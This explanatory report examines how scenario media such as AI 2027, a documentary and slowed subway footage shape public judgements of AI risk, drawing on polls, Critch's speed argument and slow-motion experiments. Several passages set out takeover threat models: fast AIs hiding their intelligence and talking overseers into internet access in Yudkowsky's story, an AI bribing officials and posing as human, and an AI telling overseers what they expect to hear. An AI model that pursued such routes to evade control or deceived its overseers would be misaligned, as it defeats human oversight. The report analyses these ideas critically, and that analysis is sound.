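# How Slow-Motion Video, Stories and Scenarios Affect Judgements of Long-Term AI Risk

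## What scenario media are and what it means to change a judgement

Scenario media are stories, films, videos and written scenarios that depict a possible future event step by step. Film-makers have shown nuclear war and climate change this way. Scenario media about artificial intelligence (AI) often portray an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A takeover need not kill anyone, since people could live on comfortably after permanently losing their say over what happens next.

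AI 2027, a written scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, follows the development of increasingly capable AI over the following few years. The AI Doc, a documentary that reached cinemas in March 2026, explores hopes and fears about AI through interviews. Some people who worry about AI risk also use slow-motion footage in conversation to suggest how humans might look to a machine that thinks far faster. Such footage is an intuition pump, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a thought experiment or image designed to make one conclusion feel natural.

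Do scenario media change how dangerous people think AI is? If so, by how much, and is the new judgement better than the old one? Much of the relevant research is about other subjects, so each result from it needs an argument for why it also applies to AI.

Psychologists suggest that a story might change readers' judgements by absorbing them, a state called narrative transportation, because absorbed readers may stop thinking of counterarguments. Names and places in a story may also reduce psychological distance, which is how remote an event feels in time, place, likelihood or relation to oneself. Detail can also mislead people into the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed event more probable than a broader event that contains it. For example, they might give "an AI escapes from a laboratory in 2031 and takes over" better odds than "an AI takes over".

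### Four things called speed

People who talk about AI and speed often mean quite different things by the word.

Playback speed is how fast footage runs compared with the event it records. If a camera takes 1,000 frames a second and a projector shows 25, one second of life fills forty seconds of screen time. Speed of thought is how many steps of reasoning a mind or machine completes per second of ordinary time. A machine that reasoned forty times faster than a person would do forty seconds' worth of human thinking in one second. People who show slowed footage hope viewers will feel this difference in speed, but the playback speed is not evidence of how fast any real machine thinks.

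The pace of the story is how quickly events follow one another within the depicted future, from sudden to gradual. It doesn't depend on playback, since a director can show fifty years of gradual loss of human control in a two-minute montage or spend three hours on the events of a single afternoon. It doesn't follow from speed of thought either, since a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than its makers might still wait months for a factory.

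Storytellers also choose when the danger arrives, which is separate from how fast it unfolds, since a sudden takeover could come in 2090 and a gradual one could have started last year. Readers who hear that "AI is moving fast" may take this as a claim about the date, the pace, or both.

The distinction matters when interpreting experiments. If researchers find that people judge a filmed action differently when the film runs slowly, that doesn't show whether a gradual AI takeover frightens readers more than a sudden one. A study of near and distant dates wouldn't show that either.

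### What can change

Researchers also use "judgement" to mean different things. Some measure the stated probability of AI catastrophe, meaning the chance a person gives that AI will cause human extinction or permanent loss of control. Others measure how worried people are, where they rank AI among other dangers, or whether they support some policy. A few measure actions, such as signing a petition, giving money or changing jobs.

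People can think AI is likely to end humanity without treating it as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), published in The Argument, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In it, 27 percent called human extinction from AI likely, while 6 percent put AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters did the first but not the second, so only about 2 percent did both.

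There are ordinary reasons for this, absurd as it looks. AI's rank among voters' priorities depends on what else is going on. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), from the polling firm Gallup, found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities that autumn. A film could double someone's worry about AI without changing its rank if the war still worried them more. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs offered an explanation closer to psychological distance. They said voters see no effect of AI in their own lives, so the danger stays theoretical.

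People can also support AI regulation without fearing extinction. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from late September, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. So at least 13 percent supported the standards without voicing concern about survival. They may have had other reasons. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent picked humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent picked autonomous AI agents. About three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A documentary that made those leaders look untrustworthy could therefore raise support for regulation without changing anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction.

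A film can also raise a viewer's stated probability of a takeover while giving them less reason to write to a senator, if it convinces them that nothing can stop one. Acting takes time or money, unlike holding an opinion, and makes sense only to people who think it will help. An experiment that measures only belief or only action therefore doesn't show how the film affected the other.

Whether a changed judgement is more accurate is a separate question. If a viewer puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent before a film and 15 percent after it, nobody can tell which number is closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true probability. Weather forecasters can check their accuracy, because rain should fall on about three in ten of the days to which they gave a 30 percent chance. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because it can happen at most once.

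Researchers can still look for signs of bad reasoning. Someone who commits the conjunction fallacy has made a mistake whatever the true risk is. It is harder to judge a viewer whose estimate jumps after a story that contained no new facts. The music may have swayed them. Or they may have said 5 percent without ever picturing how a takeover might happen, and the story showed them a route they had wrongly assumed didn't exist, which would be a decent reason to revise. Researchers can't tell which happened from the estimate alone, and they would face the same problem if it fell after a reassuring story.

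### How researchers detect a change

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to different material by chance, so that they can attribute later differences between the groups to the material. Suppose 200 people take part, and a coin flip decides whether each person watches a short film about an AI takeover or an equally long film about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates their worry from 0 to 100. The takeover group averages 56 and the other group 50.

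Whether 6 points is a lot depends on how much people's answers differ anyway. The standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of answers around their average. If it is 20 points here, the film's effect is 6 divided by 20, or 0.3 SD. Assuming the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the takeover film is more worried than about 62 percent of those who didn't. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare a study that used a 100-point scale with one that used a 7-point scale, but it doesn't show whether an effect matters in practice. With a hundred people in each group, even if the film had no effect, the coin flips would produce a gap of 6 points or more, in either direction, about one time in thirty.

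In a before-and-after study, which costs less, the researcher questions the same people before and after exposure, often with no comparison group. If worry goes from 50 to 56, the film may have caused the rise, but so may a news story that broke between the two surveys. If a second group had watched an unrelated film and gone from 50 to 53, the first film's estimated effect would be 3 points instead of 6.

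That second group might change their answers partly because they were asked the question before the film. Most people have no probability of AI catastrophe in mind, so they make one up the first time someone asks. They may then keep thinking about it, and their second answer reflects that extra thought as well as the film. They may also guess what the researcher hopes to see and answer accordingly. Other people remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent, which hides a real change.

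Careless answers can also make a film look more persuasive than it was. Some people who first mark an extreme number do so by accident or on a whim, and they tend to answer nearer the middle the second time. If a researcher singles out the initial sceptics and reports that the film moved them most, the result may be little more than this shift toward the middle.

PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary of a survey of about 570 people, reports that the answer format (a text box, a slider or buttons) affected people's first probability estimates and how much they then changed them. Researchers can guard against most of these problems by asking a comparison group the same questions, in the same format, the same number of times. They can also skip the first round of questions and rely on random assignment to make the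 groups alike.

### Where the American public stood in late 2026

Scenario media reach an audience that is already uneasy about AI. In September 2026 Politico published a poll by the research firm Public First, which questioned 2,064 US adults online between September 13 and 15. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, so 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* sensibly cautions against taking majority opinion on this subject as a proxy for reality.

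Timing may have pushed these figures up. Public First ran its poll just as current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were warning that AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown. That news could partly explain the gap between 63 percent here and 27 percent in The Argument's poll three months earlier. The wording surely contributed too, because "moderate risk" sets a much lower threshold than "likely".

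Wording also affects answers about policy. In Politico's poll, 48 percent of respondents supported a pause in AI development, 31 percent supported continuing, and the rest were unsure. Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, and 30 percent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that the public would rather slow AI than stop it. A study that offers only "pause" or "continue" will probably overstate support for stopping completely.

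Chapman University surveys Americans every year about what they fear. It gathered its 2026 data in spring, before that September's headlines. AI "harming the political process" ranked third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* gives the shares as 51.9 and 49.7 percent of just over 1,200 respondents. The margin of error is 3.79 points, so the order of places three to ten is uncertain. Popular Science also wrongly calls this the first year in which Chapman asked about AI. Chapman had already asked about AI replacing people in the workforce, which frightened 46.8 percent of respondents in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) and 49.2 percent in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American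 Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

AI can be a top-ten fear even though only 6 percent of voters name it as a top issue, because the two surveys count answers differently. Chapman ranks each item by the share of people who are afraid of it, and a person can fear any number of items. The Argument counted only each voter's top two issues. In addition, the AI fears near the top of Chapman's list concern elections and the economy, and someone can have both fears without thinking about an AI takeover.

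The longest series comes from Pew Research Center, which asks a milder question still, whether the increased use of AI in daily life leaves people more excited or more concerned. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 52 percent were more concerned than excited in June 2026. The figure was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then jumped to 52 percent in 2023. It has barely moved since, but between 2023 and 2026 concern rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64.

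This series shows no clear effect of scenario media. Pew recorded 51 percent in August 2024, 50 percent two months after AI 2027 appeared, and 52 percent three months after The AI Doc. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the latest survey, so these changes could easily be noise. But this before-and-after comparison is a very weak test, because most respondents had presumably never come across either work and the question isn't about catastrophe.

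High existing concern also limits what an experiment can show. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38 percent were already "very concerned" about human survival, the top answer, and 74 percent called it "very important" for the country to set up guardrails for AI. Neither group can register an increase on the same question after watching a film. People who choose to watch a documentary about AI probably start with even higher concern. A small effect on worry in 2026 might therefore mean that the film was weak, or that many viewers had already given the top answer. A 0-to-100 scale helps a little, since fewer people start at the very top. AI's rank among political issues has far more room to rise, though it has stayed low while a quarter of voters think extinction likely.

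## The slow-motion argument about AI speed

On June 14, 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch published a short online post recommending a slow-motion film of a subway platform to anyone who wants to explain why AI might be dangerous. Critch had been making that case, inside and outside universities, for about twelve years, and the conversations kept going the same way. Listeners asked for a story of how AI goes wrong. Once they had one, they thought of a way humanity could avoid that particular disaster and went back to believing there was no risk. They did the same with the next story. Some of them eventually noticed how many stories there were, but it took a while. (Ruling out one route to disaster removes only that route's share of the risk, so if the other routes were real, they relaxed too early.)

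So Critch began opening with a more general argument. Transistors, the tiny switches inside computer chips, can fire about ten million times faster than brain cells, so there may eventually be digital minds that run ten million times faster than ours. To those minds, people would look as still as plants or rocks. Critch pauses here to play the film for about thirty seconds, then asks the listener to imagine a year in which AI systems around the world decide and act at that speed. For the machines, that year lasts ten million years, during which humans barely move and could be used as biofuel or a source of carbon atoms. Human civilisation shows little regard for plants and insects, and Critch thinks a digital civilisation could easily treat us the same way.

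The speed gap would exist whether one AI ran everything or millions of AIs traded with each other, so a listener can't dismiss it by solving the problem in one scenario. This helps in conversation, though it also gives the listener less to check. The film helps people picture the gap, but it is not evidence about whether a machine could act as fast as it thinks or would care what happened to us.

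### The film

The footage comes from *Stainless*, a series by the Berlin-based photographer Adam Magyar, who filmed crowded platforms in New York, Berlin and Tokyo from inside arriving trains. According to Nautilus' *A Photographer Who Tinkers With Time* (2014), the trains came in at close to 30 miles an hour and the camera took about 1,300 frames a second. *The aesthetics of sloooooow motion photography*, which quotes a profile of Magyar by Joshua Hammer, adds that the manufacturer lent him the camera, a $16,000 industrial model of a kind engineers use in crash tests. Critch's clip is a two-minute excerpt from the New York film, shot at Grand Central.

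Critch told readers that the film slows people down by around 100 times, which is too high. One commenter divided the 1,300 frames recorded each second by the 50 that the video plays each second and got 26. FFOTO's gallery listing for the work, *42nd Street, New York*, confirms that the video plays at 50 frames per second and lasts 10 minutes and 49 seconds. But at 26 times slower than life, the original scene would have lasted 25 seconds, and Nautilus says it lasted about a dozen. A dozen seconds implies a factor of about 54, which is also what you get by dividing 1,300 by the 24 frames a second of ordinary cinema. One guess that fits all these figures is that the video file shows each recorded frame twice, which would make the factor 52 and the scene 12.5 seconds long.

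Much of the stillness comes from the subject, since people waiting for a train don't move much, and at 54 times slower the whole excerpt covers just over two seconds of their lives. Another commenter preferred a similar clip in which a girl runs along the platform, because her movement shows that it is a slowed film and not a photograph. The camera was carried by an ordinary train, but on screen it seems to drift past the frozen crowd at about half a mile an hour, which makes it easy to imagine a fast mind strolling among us and doing as it likes.

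Magyar told an audience that he wanted to draw attention to "the unimportant, the ignored moments", which is a different aim from making people look like rocks. Nautilus credits part of the film's success to details like the crease around a mouth. The World (2015), a public radio programme, called the series "somewhat tender" and said it was unclear whether Magyar was delighted or disturbed by the way people and technology live together. So the menace comes mostly from what Critch says before and after the clip. On its own, the footage could suggest that a faster mind would notice more about us than we notice about each other.

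### Ten million times faster, or a hundred

The factor of ten million comes from dividing a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate. A 1 gigahertz (GHz) chip ticks a billion times a second, and a neuron at 100 hertz (Hz) fires a hundred times a second:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000,000

For a mind with that advantage, one second of ordinary time would last ten million seconds, or about 116 days, and one year would last ten million years. If someone paused for two seconds before answering its question, it would wait for most of a year.

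Magyar's camera could not slow motion ten million times. At that rate, two minutes of footage would cover 12 millionths of a second. The camera takes at most 100,000 frames a second, which slows motion about 4,000 times at cinema playback speed, and Magyar used only a small part of that range.

With a factor of 100, one of our seconds lasts a minute and forty seconds for the AI. A commenter who found ten million implausible thought 100 quite possible, and thought the argument mostly survived the change. Part of it does, since a rival with a century to plan for each of our years would be alarming, but the comparison with plants and rocks gets much weaker. A five-second sentence would take a little over eight minutes to hear, and a reply that came twelve hours later would take 50 days. Writing overseas by sailing ship involved roughly similar delays, and people still managed to trade, negotiate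 and quarrel that way.

In a later social media post, Critch instead gave a range, with AI 100 to 1,000,000 times faster than people over the following decade. The top of the range is a tenth of his earlier figure because he used 1,000 Hz, the rate of the very fastest neurons, instead of 100 Hz.

### Earlier versions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described much the same idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what human minds do, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes the passage. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, running 10,000 times faster than the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If it ran a million times faster, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in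 one working day.

Those figures are right, since four hours multiplied by 10,000 is about four and a half years, a normal length for a doctorate. Bostrom then imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which the fast mind watches sink toward the carpet for "several hours". This is an exaggeration. A cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which the fast mind would experience as an hour and a quarter. The mind orders a replacement while the cup is falling, but Bostrom doesn't mention that next-day delivery would feel like a wait of about 27 years.

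Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story told from the fast thinkers' point of view. In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, the stars start to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that turns out to be a picture. The picture takes about a month and a half to arrive, and the next one comes ten years later. With so much time between pictures, physicists work out the laws of the universe the pictures come from. Millennia later, people realise that slow, rather dim aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock". Humanity appears to be a simulation running on the aliens' computer.

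People hide how clever they are, talk the aliens into giving them internet access and solve the aliens' version of protein folding. Then they send instructions to laboratories and pay a gullible alien to mix some vials that arrive in the mail. The vials produce tiny machines, which build better ones, until humanity can act in the aliens' world at its own pace. This takes three alien days, or half a billion human years. The ratio of human to alien time is about 60 billion to one, about 6,000 times larger than Critch's, so each alien second lasts around 1,900 human years.

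The story gives a more complete argument than the film because Yudkowsky saw that fast thinkers would be stuck without a fast way to act on the physical world. His humans get one by using a single slow accomplice once. But the story doesn't illustrate speed alone, because Yudkowsky also made the humans cleverer than the aliens and gave them a whole civilisation to work with. A frightened reader may be reacting to any of these three advantages.

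Yudkowsky also made the stronger claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, at least as a candidate theory, by the third frame. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) examines that claim. For an apple near the ground, Einstein's prediction differs from Newton's by something like one part in a billion. That is far too little for a webcam to detect, and extra thinking time doesn't change this. A mind could invent both theories by thought alone, as Yudkowsky says, but it would need a better experiment to find out which is true, and that experiment would run in ordinary time. Sandberg (2018), in a conceptual paper on what happens when processes speed up, makes the related point that fast decisions may be worse because the decider has little data.

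### Clock rate and speed of thought

The simplest objection to the ten-million figure is that it compares ticks of a chip's clock with firings of a neuron, and neither is a thought. The brain has tens of billions of neurons working at the same time, so a lot happens in each hundredth of a second, while a chip may need an enormous number of ticks to do anything we'd call thinking.

Suppose a 1 GHz chip runs a language model that produces 100 words a second. The chip ticks ten million times per word, which is Critch's entire factor, so the model produces words at the same rate as a neuron fires. People speak about two and a half words a second, so this machine would talk around 40 times faster than a person. That's impressive, but it's 250,000 times less than the hardware comparison suggests.

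Several commenters made versions of this point in 2022. One noted that image-recognition models far smaller than anything people worry about already struggled to handle 60 frames a second. Another pointed out that a chip has to get rid of more heat when it does more work each second. The neuron speed used in the division is also uncertain. One commenter put the median neuron at around 1 Hz and the fastest at around 1,000 Hz, so the choice of neuron alone can change the answer by a factor of a thousand.

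Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tried to allow for this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They supposed that matching one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations, and still arrived at human-quality thought 10,000 times faster than ours. This is more careful, but the 1,000 is an assumption. If the true number were 100,000, the thought would be only 100 times faster.

The hardware comparison is better read as an argument about room for improvement. If physics allows switches millions of times faster than neurons, human speed is probably far below the limit for a thinking machine. Critch wrote only that such minds were possible eventually. The claim is clearest for Bostrom's emulation, which goes through the same steps as a brain, so "10,000 times faster" has a definite meaning. An AI system with a different design may take different steps, and then no single ratio describes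 their relative speed. Researchers can still measure how long the AI and a person each take to finish the same job.

### How fast AI systems work now

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares AI agents with human workers across a range of occupations. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 percent less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast.

They also took 96.4 percent fewer actions, roughly one for every 28 of a person's. By those two averages, each action took an agent about three times as long as it took a human. An agent's action may accomplish much more than a person's, since a short program can replace hundreds of clicks. The agents finished early because they worked differently, and a person watching them step by step might have found them slow, which is not what the film depicts.

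A film faithful to that measurement would be slowed 8.5 times. Magyar's footage exaggerates the gap by a factor of about six, or three if the commenter's arithmetic is right. It is also hundreds of thousands of times too fast to show the gap Critch was talking about. The 8.5 figure leaves out the time people spend checking the work afterwards, which *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* suggests may still be necessary. If checking takes 20 minutes, a job that takes a person 100 minutes and an agent just under 12 takes almost 32 with the agent, which is about three times faster than the person alone.

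Extra time also doesn't reliably produce better work. *BIABench* (2026) tested six AI agents on analyzing biological images, running each up to three times per task. The runs that scored at least half marks took a median of 10 minutes, while those that scored almost nothing took 21. Within a given task, run time was essentially unrelated to score. Agents that get stuck probably keep going for longer, so this doesn't prove that thinking time is worthless, but it is a reason to doubt that a machine with a hundred subjective years would get a hundred years' worth of work done.

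### Waiting for the world

Critch asked listeners to imagine AI making decisions and taking actions ten million times faster than us. A commenter questioned the word "actions", since motors and other moving parts can only respond so quickly, and even light takes time to cross the planet. An AI that has to test a drug, build a factory or wait for somebody to answer the phone is limited by how long those things take, however fast it thinks.

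Another commenter calculated how much energy faster motion would require. A moving object's energy grows with the square of its speed, so moving 100 times faster takes 10,000 times the energy. A one-kilogram drone flying at 10 metres a second has 50 joules of kinetic energy. At 1,000 metres a second, about three times the speed of sound, it has 500,000. To reach that speed over the same distance, the motor must deliver the extra energy in a hundredth of the time, which takes a million times the power, so nobody who took over today's drones could fly them that fast.

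How much does this matter? Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for the same problem inside a machine. If a share *p* of a job can go *s* times faster and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose a 100-day project consists of 90 days of thinking and 10 days of experiments and waiting for approval. If an AI thinks 100 times faster than the people it replaces, the thinking takes 0.9 days and the whole project takes 10.9, about a ninth of the original time. If it thinks ten million times faster, the thinking takes less than a second and the project takes 10 days. The increase from 100 to ten million saves less than one day, even though it makes people seem as still as rocks to the AI instead of just slow to reply.

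I find no good answer to this in the numbers alone, but defenders of the argument described several ways an AI would get around the delay.

They pointed out that a fast mind could hold thousands of phone conversations at once, giving each person its full attention and weighing every sentence before it spoke. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) describes a further advantage of digital systems. Thousands of identical copies can study different data and pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

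Parallel work is different from speed, though. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it about ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would be only a little faster than one. Copies help more with phone calls, because a thousand of them can make a thousand calls in an afternoon, while a single mind of any speed has to wait for each person to finish talking.

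One sceptic in the comments asked for one concrete attack that a fast AI could carry out and people couldn't. Another commenter suggested that the AI could use its thousands of phone calls to organise a revolution. The sceptic replied that a revolution would still move at the speed of human thought, giving people a chance to notice it, and that leaders of past revolutions had often needed personal charisma and private information. A more roundabout plan followed, in which the AI earns $100 or $1,000 a day doing online jobs, passes for a human on the phone, bribes an official for a legal identity, founds a company and hires someone to act for it in person. By then the commenters were working out the details of a single story, the kind of conversation the film was supposed to replace.

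A better reply is that people's slowness gives companies and armies a reason to cut them out. In the 100-day project, suppose that nine of the ten days of waiting are for human approval. A company that keeps the approvals and has AI that thinks 100 times faster finishes in 10.9 days. A competitor with the same AI but no approvals finishes in 1.9. As AI thinks faster, waiting for people takes up a larger share of the total time, and the incentive to remove them grows. A military drone that has to wait for an operator's permission to fire could also fire sooner without the operator, even if it flew no faster. Sandberg likewise warns that speed-ups can reduce safety where there is competitive pressure, and that people can lose control of changes they can't keep track of.

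This makes the physical bottleneck less comforting than it first appears, but it also means that the danger depends on people choosing to hand over decisions, which laws and agreements can affect. The danger would arise almost as much if AI were 10 times faster than people as if it were ten million times faster, and the film conveys none of this.

A commenter also objected that speed is of little use without information, and that people could plot against an AI by meeting offline. Someone replied that in a war, or a contest between two firms, few people would choose the side that had a very secure meeting room but only four days a year to act.

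### Speed and motive

Speed might give an AI the opportunity to dispose of humanity, but not a reason to do it. Critch uses the analogy to plants to provide the reason, but the analogy is weaker than it looks. People destroy some forests because they want the land or the timber and protect others because they like them, and neither decision has much to do with how slowly trees move. Plants also still make up most of the living matter on Earth, after sharing the planet with much faster animals for hundreds of millions of years.

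Critch anticipated part of this in the later post. He allowed that AI might keep humans in something like a nature reserve but thought it unlikely, because about 99.9 percent of all species that ever lived have died out. Most of those species vanished long before there were any humans, so the figure is poor evidence about what fast thinkers do to slow ones. One commenter doubted that an AI would have a motive to destroy people, since there are better fuels and more convenient sources of carbon, and humans would be the only beings known to have created a superintelligence. The usual answer is that an indifferent machine might clear us away along with the concrete, without wanting our atoms in particular. That could be true, but it depends on the AI being indifferent, and an AI that cared about people could use its extra time to look after them.

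Other commenters worried that the film leads viewers to imagine a human being on fast-forward. A real AI might divide up the world in ways we wouldn't recognise, or learn to tell its overseers what they expect to hear because training rewarded it. One commenter had successfully introduced people to AI risk through the second problem, and thought that it, or a similarly general point such as agents' tendency to seek power, was more intuitive than the film and closer to the real dangers. A defender of the film replied that every short argument rests on assumptions, and that the popular comparison with how humans treat gorillas or ants needs more of them because it relies on AI having a mind like ours. A speed advantage, the defender argued, should turn up in most possible futures. That is a fair defence of speed as a topic but a weaker one of the footage, which shows people as someone with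 human perception would see them.

### Critch's evidence that it works

When a reader asked how often he had tried this, Critch estimated about 30 people, around 15 of whom saw the video. Everyone seemed more thoughtful after he compared humans to plants, but those who saw the video seemed to spend considerably more time coming up with their own ideas about how things could go wrong.

This is weak evidence, though it's more than most people can offer for a favourite argument. Critch didn't assign people to the video at random. He may have played it for those who already seemed interested, or after he had become better at explaining the rest. He was also the only judge of how thoughtful they were, and he knew who had seen the video. He didn't ask anyone for a probability before or afterwards, so we can't tell from the conversations whether people's stated probability of AI catastrophe went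 up. Even with random assignment, two groups of 15 would have to differ by about 0.75 standard deviations for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

The thirty-second pause might explain the result, because it gives people time to think. In most conversations about AI, they are talking or waiting to talk. Critch could have got the same response with half a minute of silence, or with Magyar's platform at normal speed. An argument from speed also did comparatively well in the AI Impacts survey, which suggests that the idea may persuade some people without the video. To separate the effect of the footage from the effects of the pause and the idea, a researcher would have to give everyone the same speech and vary only what they watched. Laboratory studies of slowed footage do vary the playback speed this way, but they ask viewers about the people on screen, not about AI.

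## What slowed footage does to viewers' judgements

Most experiments on slowed footage are about blame. Courts and sports officials replay violent acts in slow motion to see them better, and psychologists wondered whether the replay also changes what viewers think the person meant to do. Business Insider's *Juries are more likely to convict people if they watch slow-motion video* describes the trial of an armed robber who shot a Philadelphia police officer. Jurors watched the surveillance video at normal speed and slowed down, then decided that he had planned the shot rather than fired by reflex, which made it first-degree murder and meant he could face the death penalty.

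### A shooting at two speeds

*Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) describes four experiments with 1,610 people in total. Three used surveillance footage of a real killing, and one used a clip of an American football player hitting an opponent helmet to helmet. People who saw the action in slow motion thought it was more intentional than people who saw it at normal speed did.

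The researchers think slow motion has this effect because the actor seems to have had "more time to form and act on an intention", according to a passage quoted on Temple Law School's website. They asked viewers of the shooting how much time the gunman had to assess the situation before he fired, on a scale from 0 (almost none) to 100 (quite a lot). Although he had the same amount of time in both versions, the average answer was 55 at normal speed and 69 in slow motion, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64*.

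To estimate how this might affect a verdict, the researchers simulated 1,000 juries of people who had watched the footage at normal speed and 1,000 of people who had watched it in slow motion. In 39 of the normal-speed juries and 150 of the slow-motion ones, all twelve jurors agreed that the gunman had intended to kill.

That's almost four times as many, but the effect on each viewer was much smaller. If a share *p* of viewers think the gunman meant to kill, and a jury is twelve of them picked at random, the chance that all twelve agree is *p* multiplied by itself twelve times:

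0.763¹² ≈ 0.039 and 0.854¹² ≈ 0.150

About 76 percent of normal-speed viewers and 85 percent of slow-motion viewers must have thought that the man meant to kill. Slow motion changed the answer of roughly nine people in a hundred, but because all twelve jurors had to agree, slow-motion juries were about four times as likely to decide that he did.

Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* reports that slow-motion viewers felt the gunman had more time and saw more intent, even when researchers had made sure they knew exactly how much real time had passed. In the University of Virginia's *Video evidence may be misleading*, Benjamin Converse called this one of the most troubling results.

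Showing people both speeds worked better. In four more experiments, with 2,737 people, it reduced the bias but didn't remove it, as Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional* also notes. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that people who watched both versions were just under twice as likely to vote for first-degree murder as those who saw only normal speed. If about three-quarters of normal-speed viewers already thought the killing was intentional, that share couldn't nearly double, so the figure is presumably for juries rather than individuals. If so, and if the normal-speed share was similar in these experiments, about 81 percent of people who saw both versions thought the killing was intentional, roughly halfway between the other two groups.

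These findings don't show which viewers judged the gunman's intent correctly. Slow-motion viewers overestimated how long he had to think, but people watching at normal speed may have missed signs that he meant to fire.

### How long did it really take?

If slow motion makes an action seem to have taken longer, one possible reason is that viewers underestimate how much the film was slowed. Suppose a four-second basketball throw lasts 16 seconds in slow motion. A viewer has to divide 16 by the slowing factor, four, to get the true duration. A viewer who thinks the film was slowed by a factor of only 2.7 will get about six seconds.

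Sperl, Hüttner and Schroeger (2021), in *Why Do Actions in Slow Motion Appear to Last Longer?*, tested this explanation with 239 people. They asked how long various sporting actions had originally taken, and told some viewers how much each clip had been slowed. Only viewers who weren't told overestimated how long the slowed actions had taken. Schütz, Schweizer and Plessner (2021), in *The impact of video speed on the estimation of time duration*, found the same overestimation in three experiments with about 100 people each.

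If viewers see more intent because they think the action took longer, telling them how much the footage was slowed should correct both errors. *Slow motion bias* (Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger, 2023) tested this with four fouls from a college basketball game, each shown at normal, half and quarter speed. Everyone watched all twelve clips, and one group also saw a label in the corner giving the speed. After each clip, viewers rated from 0 to 10 how intentional the foul was and how much time the player had to plan it.

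Intent ratings rose as the footage slowed, by about the same amount with or without the label. Across all 102 participants, people with the label gave lower ratings overall, including for normal-speed clips. The rise was small, and ratings at quarter speed differed clearly from those at normal speed, but ratings at half speed did not.

It's less clear whether the label corrected the duration estimates. Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues (2025), in *Time and video speed perception*, describe the 2023 experiment as replicating the earlier correction. That somewhat overstates the result, because the difference between the groups went in the expected direction but was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.081). Only about 50 people estimated durations in seconds, and they did so in a second round without labels, so the informed group had to remember the labels or guess.

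The experiment also gave a reason to doubt that slow motion makes fouls look more intentional by making viewers misjudge how many seconds they lasted. Viewers who thought the players had plenty of time to plan also tended to see more intent (a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match). But viewers' estimates of how many seconds the foul took were unrelated to how intentional they thought it was. The effect may therefore depend on a vague feeling that the players had time to think, which viewers can have without misjudging how long the foul lasted. Or viewers may have given similar answers about intent and planning time because they answered the two questions together.

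Steinhof and colleagues showed 177 people short clips of a woman shaking dice, pouring tea and lighting candles. Each person saw one clip at normal speed, one slowed 2.3 times and one sped up 2.3 times. Viewers overestimated the original duration of the slowed actions by 34 percent when they typed a number of seconds, and by 14 percent when they held down a key for as long as they thought the action had taken. They underestimated the duration of actions shown at normal speed by 17 and 28 percent respectively. By either method, slowing the film made an action seem about 60 percent longer than at normal speed.

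People also underestimated the slowing, on average judging the 2.3-fold slow motion to be roughly 1.7-fold, which fits the bad-arithmetic explanation. But they had also underestimated how long the clips lasted on screen. The two errors should have roughly cancelled out, since combining people's own estimates of clip length and speed gave a result close to the true original duration. The answers people actually gave were one to two seconds longer.

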